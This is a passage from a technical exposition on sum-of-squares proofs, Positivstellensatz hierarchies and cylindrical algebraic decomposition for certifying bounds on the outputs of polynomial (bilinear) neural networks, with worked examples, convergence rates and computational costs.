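Three bilinear layers with a constant input can compute the Motzkin polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, as x²y²(x² + y² − 3) + 1. The average of three nonnegative numbers is at least their geometric mean. The geometric mean of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is x²y², so their sum is at least 3x²y² and the polynomial is never negative.

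Suppose h were a sum of squares Σ q_i². Each q_i would have degree at most 3. The coefficient of x⁶ in the sum is the sum of the squared x³ coefficients of the q_i. It is zero in h, so no q_i contains x³. With x³ gone, the coefficient of x⁴ in the sum comes only from squares of x² terms, so no q_i contains x² either. The coefficient of x² then rules out x. The same steps eliminate y³, y² and y, which leaves

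q_i = a_i + b_i xy + c_i x²y + d_i xy².

The coefficient of x²y² in the square of such a polynomial is b_i². The b_i² would therefore have to sum to −3, which is impossible.

The same argument applies to h plus any constant, so h + 1000 is not a sum of squares either. The semidefinite program therefore gives no lower bound for h, even though the minimum of h is 0.

For two layers without biases, failures begin at four inputs. Ahmadi gives an example that Raphael Robinson found soon after Motzkin's:

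x₁²(x₁ − x₄)² + x₂²(x₂ − x₄)² + x₃²(x₃ − x₄)² + 2x₁x₂x₃(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄).

### Where the test fails on the five-cycle

The five-cycle quartic p_t, which encodes whether t(I + A) − J is copositive, is nonnegative exactly when t ≥ 2, but the sum-of-squares test succeeds only when t ≥ √5 ≈ 2.236.

Changing the sign of any input leaves p_t unchanged. One can therefore average a Gram matrix over all 32 sign patterns, and the result is still a positive semidefinite Gram matrix for p_t. As Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Explicit Separators for Consecutive Levels of Parrilo's Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy*, explain, averaging removes every entry that pairs monomials with different parities, such as x₁² and x₁x₂. What remains is a 5 × 5 block for the squares x_i² and ten separate nonnegative numbers for the products x_ix_j. So p_t is a sum of squares exactly when

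t(I + A) − J = P + N,

where P is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries.

When t < √5, the matrix t(I + A) − J cannot be written as P + N, where P is positive semidefinite and N has no negative entries. To prove this, let Y have 1 on the diagonal, 0 for neighbouring vertices and (√5 − 1)/2 for the other pairs. Y has no negative entries, and it is positive semidefinite because its eigenvalues are √5, about 1.38, and 0. The traces of PY and NY are therefore nonnegative for every such P and N. But the trace of (t(I + A) − J)Y is 5(t − √5), which is negative when t < √5.

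At t = √5, the decomposition exists. P has √5 − 1 on the diagonal, (3 − √5)/2 for neighbours and −1 for the other pairs. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is about 3.09, and the remainder N has no negative entries.

For the graph problem, the bound √5 ≈ 2.236 is enough to prove that an independent set has at most 2 vertices, because its size is a whole number. For the network, p_t ≥ 0 is true for every t between 2 and √5, but the test cannot prove it.

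Parrilo (2000), in *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, repaired the case t = 2 by multiplying the quartic by the sum of the squared inputs. With s_i = x_i² and the indices running round the cycle,

(s₁ + … + s₅) p₂ = Σ_i s_i(s_{i−1} + s_i + s_{i+1} − s_{i+2} − s_{i+3})² + 4 Σ_i s_{i−1}s_is_{i+1}.

Every term on the right is a positive multiple of a square. The earlier proof that p₂ is nonnegative needed a different formula depending on which input was largest, but this identity covers all five cases.

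### Multipliers

If σp is a sum of squares for some nonzero sum of squares σ, then p is nonnegative, by the continuity argument used earlier to prove convexity. Vargas and Laurent (2023), in *Copositive matrices, sums of squares and the stability number of a graph*, give a multiplier for Motzkin's polynomial:

(x² + y²)² h(x, y) = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² − 2)² + (x² − y²)².

Emil Artin proved in 1927 that every nonnegative polynomial can be multiplied by some nonzero sum of squares to give another sum of squares. This doesn't give a practical algorithm, because the multiplier's degree may be very high. Once the degree is fixed, a semidefinite program can search for the multiplier and the squares together, but Blekherman and Wesner describe the known bounds on the degree as poorly understood.

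Bruce Reznick proved that if a form is positive everywhere except at the origin, some power of x₁² + … + x_n² works as the multiplier. If an output contains only even powers of each input, as when it encodes copositivity, substituting z_i = x_i² allows an even simpler proof by George Pólya's method, used earlier on the simplex. Pólya proved that if the resulting form f is positive at every nonzero vector z with nonnegative entries, then for some r, (z₁ + … + z_n)^r f(z) has no negative coefficients. For example, z₁² − z₁z₂ + z₂² has a negative coefficient, but multiplying it by z₁ + z₂ gives z₁³ + z₂³.

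Both theorems require strict positivity. If a form is zero at some nonzero input, multiplying it by a power of x₁² + … + x_n² may never give a sum of squares, however high the power. Adding a sixth input that the five-cycle network ignores is enough to cause this. Suppose (x₁² + … + x₆²)^r p₂ were a sum of squares, and set x₆ = 1. The lowest-degree terms of the product are then p₂. The lowest-degree terms of a sum of squares are themselves a sum of squares, since squares cannot cancel, but p₂ is not one. *Exactness of Parrilo's conic approximations for copositive matrices* (2021) uses this argument to build copositive matrices that no such power certifies. In this example, leaving x₆ out of the multiplier fixes the problem.

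The power needed can also depend on the units of the inputs. Halving x₁ and doubling x₂ in p₂ doesn't affect whether the output can be negative. But Shen and Zhong proved that adding (x₁² + … + x₅²)²/300 to the rescaled form produces a form that needs the second power of the multiplier, although the first was enough for p₂. They also found forms that need the third and fourth powers. For every r, some rescaling of the five inputs makes the r-th power insufficient.

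Before trying higher powers, it makes sense to rescale the inputs so that the matrix's diagonal entries are all 1. Vargas and Laurent report that the first power always suffices for 5 × 5 copositive matrices of this form.

### How rare sums of squares become

In *There are Significantly More Nonnegative Polynomials than Sums of Squares*, Blekherman compared the volume of the nonnegative forms with that of the sums of squares, among forms of degree 2d in n variables whose average on the unit sphere is 1. If D is the dimension of this space, taking the D-th root of the ratio of the two volumes turns it into a ratio of widths. For fixed degree, this ratio of widths grows in proportion to n^((d−1)/2).

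For quartics, this is √n. Since D is about n⁴/24, the fraction of nonnegative quartics that are sums of squares falls towards zero extremely fast as n grows.

Sum-of-squares bounds look much better in experiments on small problems. In *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017) computed these lower bounds for quartic forms with random coefficients and up to 25 inputs, bounding their minimum over the unit sphere. In every case, they found an input that attained the bound, so the bound was exact.

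The two results are compatible because Blekherman's theorem is about large n and a different distribution of polynomials. The choice of monomials also matters. Rojas and Sethuraman (2009) refine the volume bounds in *Refined Asymptotics for Multigraded Sums of Squares* and find that for some sets of monomials, the method may still work on most inputs. Trained networks follow neither distribution, so we can infer little from these results about how often the test would succeed on them.

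### The size of the matrix

The Gram matrix has C(n+d, d) rows. For a quartic in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it has 308,505 rows. Storing this matrix in double precision takes about 760 gigabytes, and its entries must satisfy about 16 billion linear equations. A third bilinear layer raises the number of rows to about 16 billion.

Problems become too large long before that. With 50 inputs, a quartic's Gram matrix has 879,801 distinct entries, which Ahmadi and Majumdar called well beyond what was possible in 2017. Their semidefinite programs took 0.24 seconds for 10 inputs, 82 seconds for 20 and 18 minutes for 25 on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which could not hold larger ones.

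### Cheaper tests and what they give up

Ahmadi and Majumdar require G to be diagonally dominant, a stronger condition than positive semidefiniteness but easier to check. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues. This condition restricts the sums of squares to those built only from m_i² and (m_i ± m_j)², where m_i and m_j are monomials, and a linear program can find them. A scaled version of the condition allows any square of the form (αm_i + βm_j)², but it requires a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program and much easier than a semidefinite one.

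The table shows their results for random quartic forms on the unit sphere.

| Squares allowed | Lower bound, 25 inputs | Time, 25 inputs | Time, 70 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.71 (exact) | 1,069 s | Out of memory |
| (αm_i + βm_j)² | −25.79 | 9 s | 295 s |
| m_i² and (m_i ± m_j)² | −26.45 | 16 s | 343 s |

The bounds that are faster to compute are about seven times too low. Multiplying by x₁² + … + x_n² first improves them only to about −23 and takes six to nine minutes. On other problems, the scaled version comes much closer to the full semidefinite program. For an option-pricing problem with 50 assets, it gave an upper bound of 19.4 in 24 seconds, while the full semidefinite program gave 18.8 in 42 minutes and the linear program gave 252.

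These tests can also miss very simple facts. The quadratic form (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² + ½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) is obviously positive, but Ahmadi and Majumdar proved that neither version certifies it, even after multiplying it by any power of x₁² + x₂² + x₃². But a linear program can prove that Motzkin's form is nonnegative after multiplying it by the square of that sum, while the full semidefinite test can't prove this without a multiplier.

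*A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that one can make the same substitution in other semidefinite programs. For the earlier bound on a quadratic form over ±1 inputs, this requires D − Q to be diagonally dominant. The best bound is then the sum of Q's diagonal entries and the absolute values of its off-diagonal entries. Bounding each term separately gives the same result, so the substitution removes all the benefit of the semidefinite program.

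Symmetry reduces the computation without weakening the test. If an output is even in each of 784 inputs, the sign argument used for the five-cycle splits the quartic's Gram matrix into 306,936 one-by-one blocks and one block with 784 rows. The closed form of a trained network rarely has this symmetry.

Sparsity helps when few inputs interact. Some monomials can be removed without loss, by the kind of argument that left only four for Motzkin's polynomial. In general, if the Newton polytope of p is the smallest convex set that contains the exponent vectors of all its terms, the squares only need monomials whose exponent vectors lie in that polytope scaled by 1/2.

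One can go further by letting each square use only inputs that interact with one another. If 784 inputs lie in a row and only inputs within the same ten consecutive positions interact, a quartic needs 775 blocks with 66 rows each, instead of one matrix with 308,505 rows. This restriction can lose proofs, because some polynomials can be written as sums of squares only if the squares mix distant inputs. A network with dense weight matrices has no such pattern to exploit.

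In *Neural Sum-of-Squares*, Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict which monomials the squares need. If the predicted list is too short, their algorithm adds monomials and solves again, until it reaches the full list from the Newton polytope. A bad prediction therefore slows the algorithm but can't produce a false certificate. For polynomials with 6 variables and degree 20, the method took 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 87 seconds for the fastest of the three established solvers they tested. With 100 variables and degree 10, it took 18 seconds, while the other solvers ran out of memory or time.

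However, the test polynomials were synthetic. Pelleriti and colleagues built each one from a small set of monomials, about 20 on average for the 100-variable problems, so a short list was certain to exist. A dense polynomial has no short list, because every term of p must be a product of two monomials on the list. A quartic in 784 inputs whose 16 billion coefficients are all nonzero needs at least 178,000 monomials, more than half of the full list of 308,505.

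### From solver output to an exact proof

As with any semidefinite program, one has to round the solver's output to exact fractions before it can be used as a proof. One then has to correct the rounded entries of G so that the coefficient equations hold exactly. Each entry of G affects only one coefficient of p, so Shen and Zhong can correct each coefficient separately, spreading its error over the entries that contribute to it. If the smallest eigenvalue of G was larger than the total change, the corrected matrix is still positive semidefinite.

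This fails if the claimed bound is tight, meaning that p(x̄) = 0 at some input x̄. Then m(x̄)ᵀGm(x̄) = 0, and since G is positive semidefinite, Gm(x̄) = 0. Every Gram matrix for p therefore has a zero eigenvalue, and rounding can make that eigenvalue negative.

The quartic 1 + x + 3x² − x³ + x⁴ shows both cases. At its exact minimum, about 0.9214, the free entry a has only one possible value, an irrational number near −0.0996. Rounding it to −0.1 gives a matrix with a negative eigenvalue. For the slightly weaker claim p ≥ 0.92, a = −0.1 works, and the matrix

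[ 0.08  0.5  −0.1 ; 0.5  3.2  −0.5 ; −0.1  −0.5  1 ]

is an exact certificate.

Shen and Zhong faced the same obstacle with rescaled versions of p₂, which have at least five zeros on the unit sphere, not counting sign changes. They added a small positive form to move away from the zeros and set the solver to maximise the smallest eigenvalue of G instead of returning any solution. Even so, the entries of one certificate for five inputs have a common denominator of around 10¹².

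Solvers can also be wrong about whether a certificate exists. Near one extreme rescaling, a solver reported that a form needed a correction of 0.00119 before the third power of the multiplier worked, although a smaller correction sufficed for the second power. The third power cannot need a larger correction than the second, and a different solver reported that no correction was needed. When a solver finds no certificate, a matrix like Y for the five-cycle can prove in exact arithmetic that none exists.

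### Proofs with enormous numbers

The ellipsoid method cannot always find a sum-of-squares proof of degree d in time n^O(d), even when one exists. Researchers had often stated that it could, but Ryan O'Donnell gave a counterexample in 2017. He described a system of polynomial equations with small coefficients and a claim that has a degree-2 proof, but every such proof contains numbers with exponentially many digits.

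This can't happen with the plain test. Let the inputs be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let S be the average of m(x)m(x)ᵀ. The average of p is then the trace of GS, which is at least the trace of G times the smallest eigenvalue of S. That eigenvalue is positive and depends only on n and d, so the average of p limits how large the entries of G can be.

The trouble starts when a proof also uses equations. This happens if one treats hidden units as extra variables to avoid writing out the closed form, or adds constraints that describe a bounded domain. The proof then has the form

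p = (sum of squares) + Σ_j r_jg_j,

where the equations g_j = 0 hold for all allowed inputs and the r_j are arbitrary polynomials. Nothing in this formula limits the size of the r_j, because large terms can cancel.

*Monomial-size vs. Bit-complexity in Sums-of-Squares and Polynomial Calculus* (2021) shows how repeated squaring produces large numbers. The first equation sets a quantity to ½, and each later one sets the next quantity to the square of the previous one. After n steps the value is about 2^(−2ⁿ), and deriving a contradiction from it requires a coefficient of about 2^(2ⁿ). Each squaring equation has degree 2 and few terms. A deep stack of squaring layers has the same structure when written as one equation per hidden unit.

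O'Donnell asked whether restricting every variable to two values would keep the coefficients in these proofs small. Raghavendra and Weitz (2017), in *On the Bit Complexity of Sum-of-Squares Proofs*, showed that it doesn't by constructing a system with such variables and a polynomial that has a degree-2 proof of nonnegativity. Any proof with small coefficients for this polynomial needs degree at least on the order of √n. They also gave a condition that guarantees small coefficients and holds for many standard problems, including finding the largest clique in a graph.

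*On the Degree Automatability of Sum-of-Squares Proofs* (2025) shows that, for several kinds of system, coefficients stay small at any fixed degree without the preprocessing that earlier results required. It also reports that one can compute sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs in polynomial time under mild conditions. This result covers the two-layer networks that encode copositivity.

*Ideal Membership in Polynomial Calculus* (2026) adds further classes of systems. Its criterion uses a simpler kind of proof, which derives new equations from the given ones by adding and multiplying. If one can always decide efficiently which equations of degree d have such a derivation, then one can replace any sum-of-squares proof of degree 2d with one of degree O(d) whose coefficients have manageable length, while introducing an arbitrarily small error in the bound. As of September 2026, it was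 still an open problem whether one can always find fixed-degree proofs in polynomial time.

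## Proving bounds on a ball or a box

Most outputs have no upper bound over the whole input space. If p exceeds c somewhere outside the domain, c − p is negative there and can't be a sum of squares, even if p ≤ c at every allowed input. A proof for a limited domain therefore has to use the inequalities that define the domain. On a ball or a box, such a proof exists whenever p < c at every point of the domain, but the proof may have far too high a degree to compute.

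### How the domain enters the proof

Let the domain be the set of inputs where the polynomials g₁, …, g_m are all nonnegative. To prove that p is nonnegative there, one looks for sums of squares σ₀, …, σ_m with

p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σ_m g_m.

Inside the domain, no term on the right is negative. Outside it, some g_i is negative, so p can be negative too. For example, 1 − x is nonnegative on the interval from −1 to 1 but not beyond it, and

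1 − x = ½(1 − x)² + ½(1 − x²).

If a constraint is an equation g_i = 0, its multiplier can be any polynomial, because the product is zero on the domain anyway.

Two earlier certificates already have this form. The S-lemma's proof for a ball multiplies the single constraint by a constant λ. The semidefinite bound for a box multiplies each constraint 1 − x_i² by a constant D_ii:

D₁₁ + … + D_nn − xᵀQx = xᵀ(D − Q)x + Σ_i D_ii(1 − x_i²).

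Higher-degree proofs let these multipliers depend on x.

A proof can also multiply constraints by one another. Take the earlier example S = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, whose minimum on the box is −1. With the constraints written as 1 + x_i ≥ 0 and 1 − x_i ≥ 0,

1 + S = ½(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) + ½(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

Every factor is nonnegative on the box, so this line proves that S ≥ −1. The drawback of products is that m constraints have 2^m of them. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, with one constraint 1 − x_i² per pixel, that is about 10²³⁶. A proof of degree 4 can use only products of at most two of these constraints, but there are still 307,721 of those, counting the empty product, each with its own multiplier. Without products there are only 785 multipliers.

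### When a proof exists

Theorems that guarantee such proofs are called Positivstellensätze. *An Overview of Convergence Rates for Sum of Squares Hierarchies* (Laurent and Slot, 2024) states the three main ones.

Jean-Louis Krivine (1964) and Gilbert Stengle (1974) proved the most general. It puts no condition on the domain and covers polynomials that touch zero. A polynomial p is nonnegative on the domain exactly when

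A · p = p^(2k) + B

for some whole number k and some A and B, each of which is a sum of products of constraints with sum-of-squares multipliers. The identity is a proof because at an allowed input with p < 0, the left side would be at most zero and the right side would be positive. It is awkward for finding the best bound c, however. With p replaced by c − p, the unknown c multiplies the unknown A, so one has to guess c and solve a separate semidefinite program for each guess.

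Konrad Schmüdgen removed the factor A in 1991. If the domain is bounded and p is strictly positive on it, then p itself is a sum of products of the constraints, each multiplied by a sum of squares.

In 1993, Mihai Putinar showed that the products are also unnecessary if the constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition, so that p = σ₀ + Σσ_i g_i. The condition requires that for some number R, the polynomial R − (x₁² + … + x_n²) also has the form σ₀ + Σσ_i g_i, which proves that the domain is bounded. A ball around the origin satisfies the condition because its constraint is already a polynomial of this kind. A box does too, because adding up the constraints 1 − x_i² gives n − (x₁² + … + x_n²).

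Nie and Schweighofer point out in *On the complexity of Putinar's Positivstellensatz* that a bounded domain doesn't always satisfy the condition. For example, the constraints x₁ ≥ ½, x₂ ≥ ½ and x₁x₂ ≤ 1 keep both inputs between ½ and 2, but they can't be combined to prove a bound on x₁² + x₂² without multiplying constraints together. Adding a redundant constraint, here 5 − x₁² − x₂² ≥ 0, fixes this without changing the domain.

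Motzkin's polynomial shows why boundedness matters. Over all of space there are no constraints, so a proof can use only the sum of squares σ₀, and adding a constant to this polynomial never makes it a sum of squares. On a ball of any radius, Putinar's theorem guarantees a proof that the polynomial plus any positive constant is nonnegative.

Strict positivity also matters. The polynomial (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) is nonnegative on the square but zero on its edges, and it has no proof of nonnegativity without products of constraints. Adding a constant ε > 0 makes such a proof possible, but *Degree bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the hypercube* (Baldi and Slot, 2023) shows that the required degree grows without limit as ε shrinks. With products, degree 4 is always enough, because the original polynomial is itself a product of two constraints.

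### Solving one degree at a time

The theorems of Schmüdgen and Putinar don't say in advance what degree a proof needs. Around 2000, Lasserre and Parrilo turned them into a practical procedure that tries one degree after another. At level k, a semidefinite program finds the smallest c for which

c − p = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σ_m g_m,

where no term on the right has degree above 2k. Each multiplier has its own Gram matrix, set up as for an ordinary sum of squares. If the resulting bound is too weak, one raises k by 1 and solves again.

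Every level gives a sound upper bound. The bounds never get worse as the level increases, because a proof at level k is also a proof at level k + 1. Under the Archimedean condition, they converge to the true maximum. If the network's output at some allowed input equals the bound, the bound is exact. The lowest usable level is half the degree of p, which is 1 for one bilinear layer, 2 for two layers and 4 for three layers.

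The example S shows what a second level can add. Let the domain be the eight corners of the box, so x_i² = 1 for each input. At level 1, the useful square is

(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² = 3 + 2S,

which gives S ≥ −1.5, the same value as the earlier relaxations. At level 2, one can also square quadratic polynomials, including S itself. At the corners, (x₁x₂)(x₂x₃) = x₁x₃, and the other cross terms simplify in the same way, so S² = 3 + 2S. Therefore

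((1 + S)/2)² = (1 + 2S + S²)/4 = 1 + S.

The right side equals a square, so S ≥ −1, and this bound is exact. The equation S² = 3 + 2S also factors as (S − 3)(S + 1) = 0, so S takes only the values 3 and −1 at the corners. The Gram matrix grows from four rows to seven, with one row each for the constant, the three inputs and their three pairwise products. This proof holds only at the corners, but the bound extends to the whole box because S is linear in each input.

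### Binary inputs need at most n levels

For n inputs of plus or minus one, level n is always exact. For each corner a, define

δ_a(x) = ∏_i (1 + a_i x_i)/2,

which is 1 at a and 0 at every other corner. If p is nonnegative at all the corners, then it agrees there with Σ_a p(a) δ_a(x)², a sum of squares of polynomials of degree n. This proof lists all 2ⁿ values of p, so it is no shorter than checking every corner. *Directed Steiner Tree and the Lasserre Hierarchy* (2011) proves the same fact for 0/1 inputs in terms of the relaxation, by showing that every solution at level n is an average of genuine 0/1 solutions.

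In the worst case, one can't do much better. Laurent and Slot report that the number of levels needed on binary inputs is proportional to n. *A Lasserre Lower Bound for the Min-Sum Single Machine Scheduling Problem* (2015) credits Dima Grigoriev with an example, random systems of 3XOR equations, each of which fixes the product of three ±1 inputs. The number of satisfied equations is then a cubic polynomial. Even with a number of levels proportional to n, the proof method fails to show that the equations can't all hold. Gaussian elimination settles the same question quickly, so the problem is easy and the failure comes from the proof method.

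In between, the error falls gradually. Laurent and Slot showed in *Sum-of-squares hierarchies for binary polynomial optimization* (2020) that at level tn, for a fixed t between 0 and ½, the worst-case error is of order ½ − √(t(1 − t)) as n grows. This falls from 0.5 at t = 0 to 0.2 at t = 0.1. For 100 inputs, t = 0.1 means level 10, where the Gram matrix has about 2 × 10¹³ rows.

### How the error falls on a ball or a box

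When the inputs are continuous, no fixed level is exact for every polynomial, so we need to know how fast the error shrinks as k grows. Nie and Schweighofer proved the first general bound, but it is weak. Under the Archimedean condition, the error is at most a constant divided by a power of log k. Even if that power is 1, halving the guaranteed error requires squaring k.

Lorenzo Baldi and Bernard Mourrain replaced the logarithm with a power of k. Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński (2022), in *On Łojasiewicz Inequalities and the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz*, improved the power so that it depends only on the Łojasiewicz exponent L. At a small distance t outside the domain, some constraint is negative by at least a constant times t^L. For a box with constraints 1 − x_i², L is 1 and the error was at most of order k^(−1/10), so halving this bound still multiplied the degree by about 1,000.

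Special domains allow better rates. *The sum-of-squares hierarchy on the sphere, and applications in quantum information theory* (Fang and Fawzi, 2019) shows that if a form p of even degree lies between 0 and 1 on the unit sphere, the hierarchy can prove that p + ε is nonnegative there for an error ε of order (n/k)².

- Let K be the operation that replaces p(x) with a weighted average of the values p(y) over the sphere, with weights q(⟨x, y⟩)² for some one-variable polynomial q of degree k.
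- If p is nonnegative, each term p(y) q(⟨x, y⟩)² is a nonnegative multiple of a square in x, so the average is a sum of squares.
- Choose q so that the weight is concentrated near y = x. Then K barely changes p, and neither does its inverse K⁻¹.
- If ε is larger than that small change, K⁻¹(p + ε) is still nonnegative. Applying K to it gives back p + ε, which is therefore a sum of squares on the sphere.

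*An effective version of Schmüdgen's Positivstellensatz for the hypercube* (Laurent and Slot, 2021) adapted this argument to the box and obtained an error of order 1/k². Its weights are products of one factor per input. The proof for each factor uses that input's constraint, 1 − x_i², so the combined proof needs products of constraints. Baldi and Slot obtained an error of order 1/k without such products, and *Squared polynomial approximation kernels for the hypercube* improved this to (log k)³/k² in May 2026.

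Fang and Fawzi had shown that their estimate for these weighted averages was the best possible up to constants. This limited what their proof technique could show, but the hierarchy itself converges faster. In October 2026, Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues proved in *Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* that the error on a box is at most of order 1/k⁴, with or without products. They used generative AI extensively to find the results and published a Lean proof of each one.

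The same rate holds for every Archimedean description in which, at each point of the domain, the active constraints (those equal to zero there) have linearly independent gradients. The usual descriptions of spheres, balls and simplices meet these conditions. So does the description of a pixel box intersected with a ball around a test image, except at the finitely many radii where the ball's surface just touches a face, edge or corner of the box.

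On a box, 1/k⁴ is also the best possible rate. Without products, (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) attains it, whereas Baldi and Slot could only show that the error for this polynomial is at least of order 1/k⁸. With products, the worst case is a quartic form that two bilinear layers can compute:

x₁⁴ + x₂²x₃² + x₃²x₄² + x₄²x₂² − 4x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The table compares the earlier guarantees with the new ones.

| Domain | Products of constraints | Error guaranteed before October 2026 | Error guaranteed now |
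|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Allowed | 1/k² | 1/k⁴, best possible |
| Box | Not allowed | (log k)³/k² | 1/k⁴, best possible |
| Sphere or ball | Make no difference | 1/k² | 1/k⁴ |
| Any bounded domain | Allowed | 1/k^(1/L) | (log k)²/k², best possible |
| Any Archimedean description | Not allowed | 1/k^(1/(2L)) | (log k)⁴/k², best possible |

The general rates in the last two rows are slower because some descriptions are degenerate at the boundary. The interval from −1 to 1 shows the effect. The constraint 1 − x² ≥ 0 gave an exact proof of 1 − x ≥ 0 at level 1. The constraint (1 − x)³(1 + x) ≥ 0 describes the same interval, but its first two derivatives are zero at x = 1. With this constraint, the best proof at level 2 is

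5/4 − x = (½ + x − x²)² + (1 − x)³(1 + x),

which shows only that 1 − x ≥ −¼. Henrion and Safey El Din (2026), in *Convergence rate of the moment-SOS hierarchy for univariate polynomial optimization*, give an example with error exactly 1/(2k(k − 1)) at level k, and this constraint has that error. It is ¼ at level 2 and still 1/180 at level 10. They also proved that on a bounded domain with one input, no description makes the rate worse than 1/k². It therefore pays to state a domain with the simplest constraints available.

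### What a guaranteed accuracy costs

A convergence rate translates into a matrix size only if its constants are known. For a quartic form in n inputs on the unit sphere, the constants in Fang and Fawzi's proof give an error of at most 36(n/k)² times the output's range, once k is at least 4n. To guarantee an error of 1% of the range with ten inputs, one needs

36 × (10/k)² = 0.01, so k = 600.

The Gram matrix then has one row for each monomial of degree 600 in ten variables, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ rows, and storing a single row would take 240 million terabytes.

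The guarantee for a box is even less practical. With the constants that *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets* (2026) lists for Laurent and Slot's theorem, it requires a proof of degree about 600,000 to reach the same accuracy for a quartic in ten inputs.

The new rate of 1/k⁴ should reduce these numbers greatly, but Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues don't give explicit constants. Under the optimistic assumption that the error on the sphere is (n/k)⁴ times the range, an error of 1% with ten inputs would need level 32, where the matrix has about 350 million rows.

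In practice, the size of the matrix decides which levels one can run. For a general polynomial, the largest Gram matrix at level k has C(n+k, k) rows:

| Inputs | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 | 1,001 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,326 | 23,426 | 316,251 |
| 784 | 785 | 308,505 | 81 million | 16 billion |

In Ahmadi and Majumdar's experiments, level 2 already could not be solved for 50 inputs, so users rarely go past the first or second level. With hundreds of inputs, level 1 is usually the only option, and its closed form covers only networks with a single bilinear layer.

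The low levels of the hierarchy often do much better than their guarantees, as with Ahmadi and Majumdar's exact bounds for random quartics. Some theory supports this. Laurent and Slot describe a result by Francis Bach and Alessandro Rudi for minimising a polynomial over a box, using products of constraints. If the matrix of second derivatives is positive definite at the minimiser, the error shrinks exponentially in k. Under a similar condition, Jiawang Nie proved that the hierarchy becomes exact at some finite level on general domains, but he did not bound that level.

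Almost all polynomials satisfy these conditions, but many networks don't. A bilinear layer with 256 units applies 512 linear functions to its input. If the input has 784 pixels, it can change in at least 272 independent directions without affecting any of these functions. The output is constant along those directions, so its matrix of second derivatives can't be positive definite anywhere.

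## Deciding exactly with real algebra

Sum-of-squares methods return "unknown" when a proof needs a higher degree than a computer can handle. Methods from real algebra always reach an answer, whatever the degree of the network and even when there are flat directions. They take time at least exponential in the number of inputs, so they suit networks with very few inputs.

### Network claims as sentences about real numbers

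These methods apply to any statement built from polynomial equations and inequalities with "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), where the variables range over the real numbers. Hidden units can again serve as extra variables in place of the closed form. For the earlier two-layer network that computes x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, the claim that the output is at most 1 on the unit circle is

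∀x₁, x₂, h₁, h₂: if x₁² + x₂² = 1 and h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁² − x₂², then 2h₁² + h₂² ≤ 1.

Some layers that are not polynomials can also be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. A ReLU unit y = max(0, x) satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, and either y = 0 or y = x. For RMSNorm, one adds a variable s > 0 with ns² = x₁² + … + x_n² and defines each output y_i by s·y_i = x_i. Normalisation, the hardest obstacle to a closed form, is therefore not a problem here, but softmax is, because it uses exponentials.

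Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s, and published in 1948, that an algorithm can decide every such sentence. The algorithm removes one quantifier at a time. For example, "there exists x with x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, a condition without x. Similar conditions exist for polynomials of every degree, because the number of real roots depends only on the signs of finitely many expressions in the coefficients. Once no variables are left, the sentence is a comparison of numbers. No fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time of Tarski's procedure, so nobody uses it in practice.

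The theorem depends on the inputs being real numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's recent proof that the same is true for rational numbers. So no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial network, whether some input with rational coordinates makes the output exactly zero, although an algorithm can do this for real inputs.

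### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

George Collins published the first usable algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), in 1975. It cuts the input space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial in the sentence changes sign, then checks one sample point in each cell.

The earlier classification margin is B = x² − y². The ball of radius 1 around the test input (2, 0) is the set of points where A = (x − 2)² + y² − 1 is at most zero. The claim is that B is positive throughout this ball.

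1. Project onto the x-axis by finding every x where the picture above it changes. The two roots of A in y merge at x = 1 and x = 3, and the two roots of B merge at x = 0. A and B share a root only if 2x² − 4x + 3 = 0, which has no real solution.
2. The points 0, 1 and 3 divide the x-axis into seven pieces, the three points and four open intervals. Pick a sample in each, such as −1, 0, ½, 1, 2, 3 and 4.
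3. Above each sample, the roots of A and B divide the vertical line into points and intervals. Above x = 2, for example, the roots are −2, −1, 1 and 2, which gives nine cells. The total is 41.

Only five cells lie in the ball. Their sample points (1, 0), (2, −1), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 0) have margins 1, 3, 4, 3 and 9, so the claim is true.

CAD can also treat a quantity as an unknown parameter. If the squared radius is s, the condition for a shared root becomes 2x² − 4x + 4 − s = 0, which has a real solution exactly when s ≥ 2. The algorithm then returns s < 2 as the exact condition for a positive margin, which agrees with the radius √2 found earlier from the S-lemma.

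With more inputs, the algorithm repeats the projection until one variable is left. Each projection roughly squares the degree, because the values where two roots of a degree-d polynomial merge are the zeros of its discriminant, which can have degree d(d − 1). For a single quartic in five inputs, the four projections can reach degrees 12, 132, 17,292 and about 299 million. With ten inputs, the bound is around 10²⁷¹. The number of polynomials also grows, since every pair can share roots. The running time is therefore doubly exponential in the number of variables.

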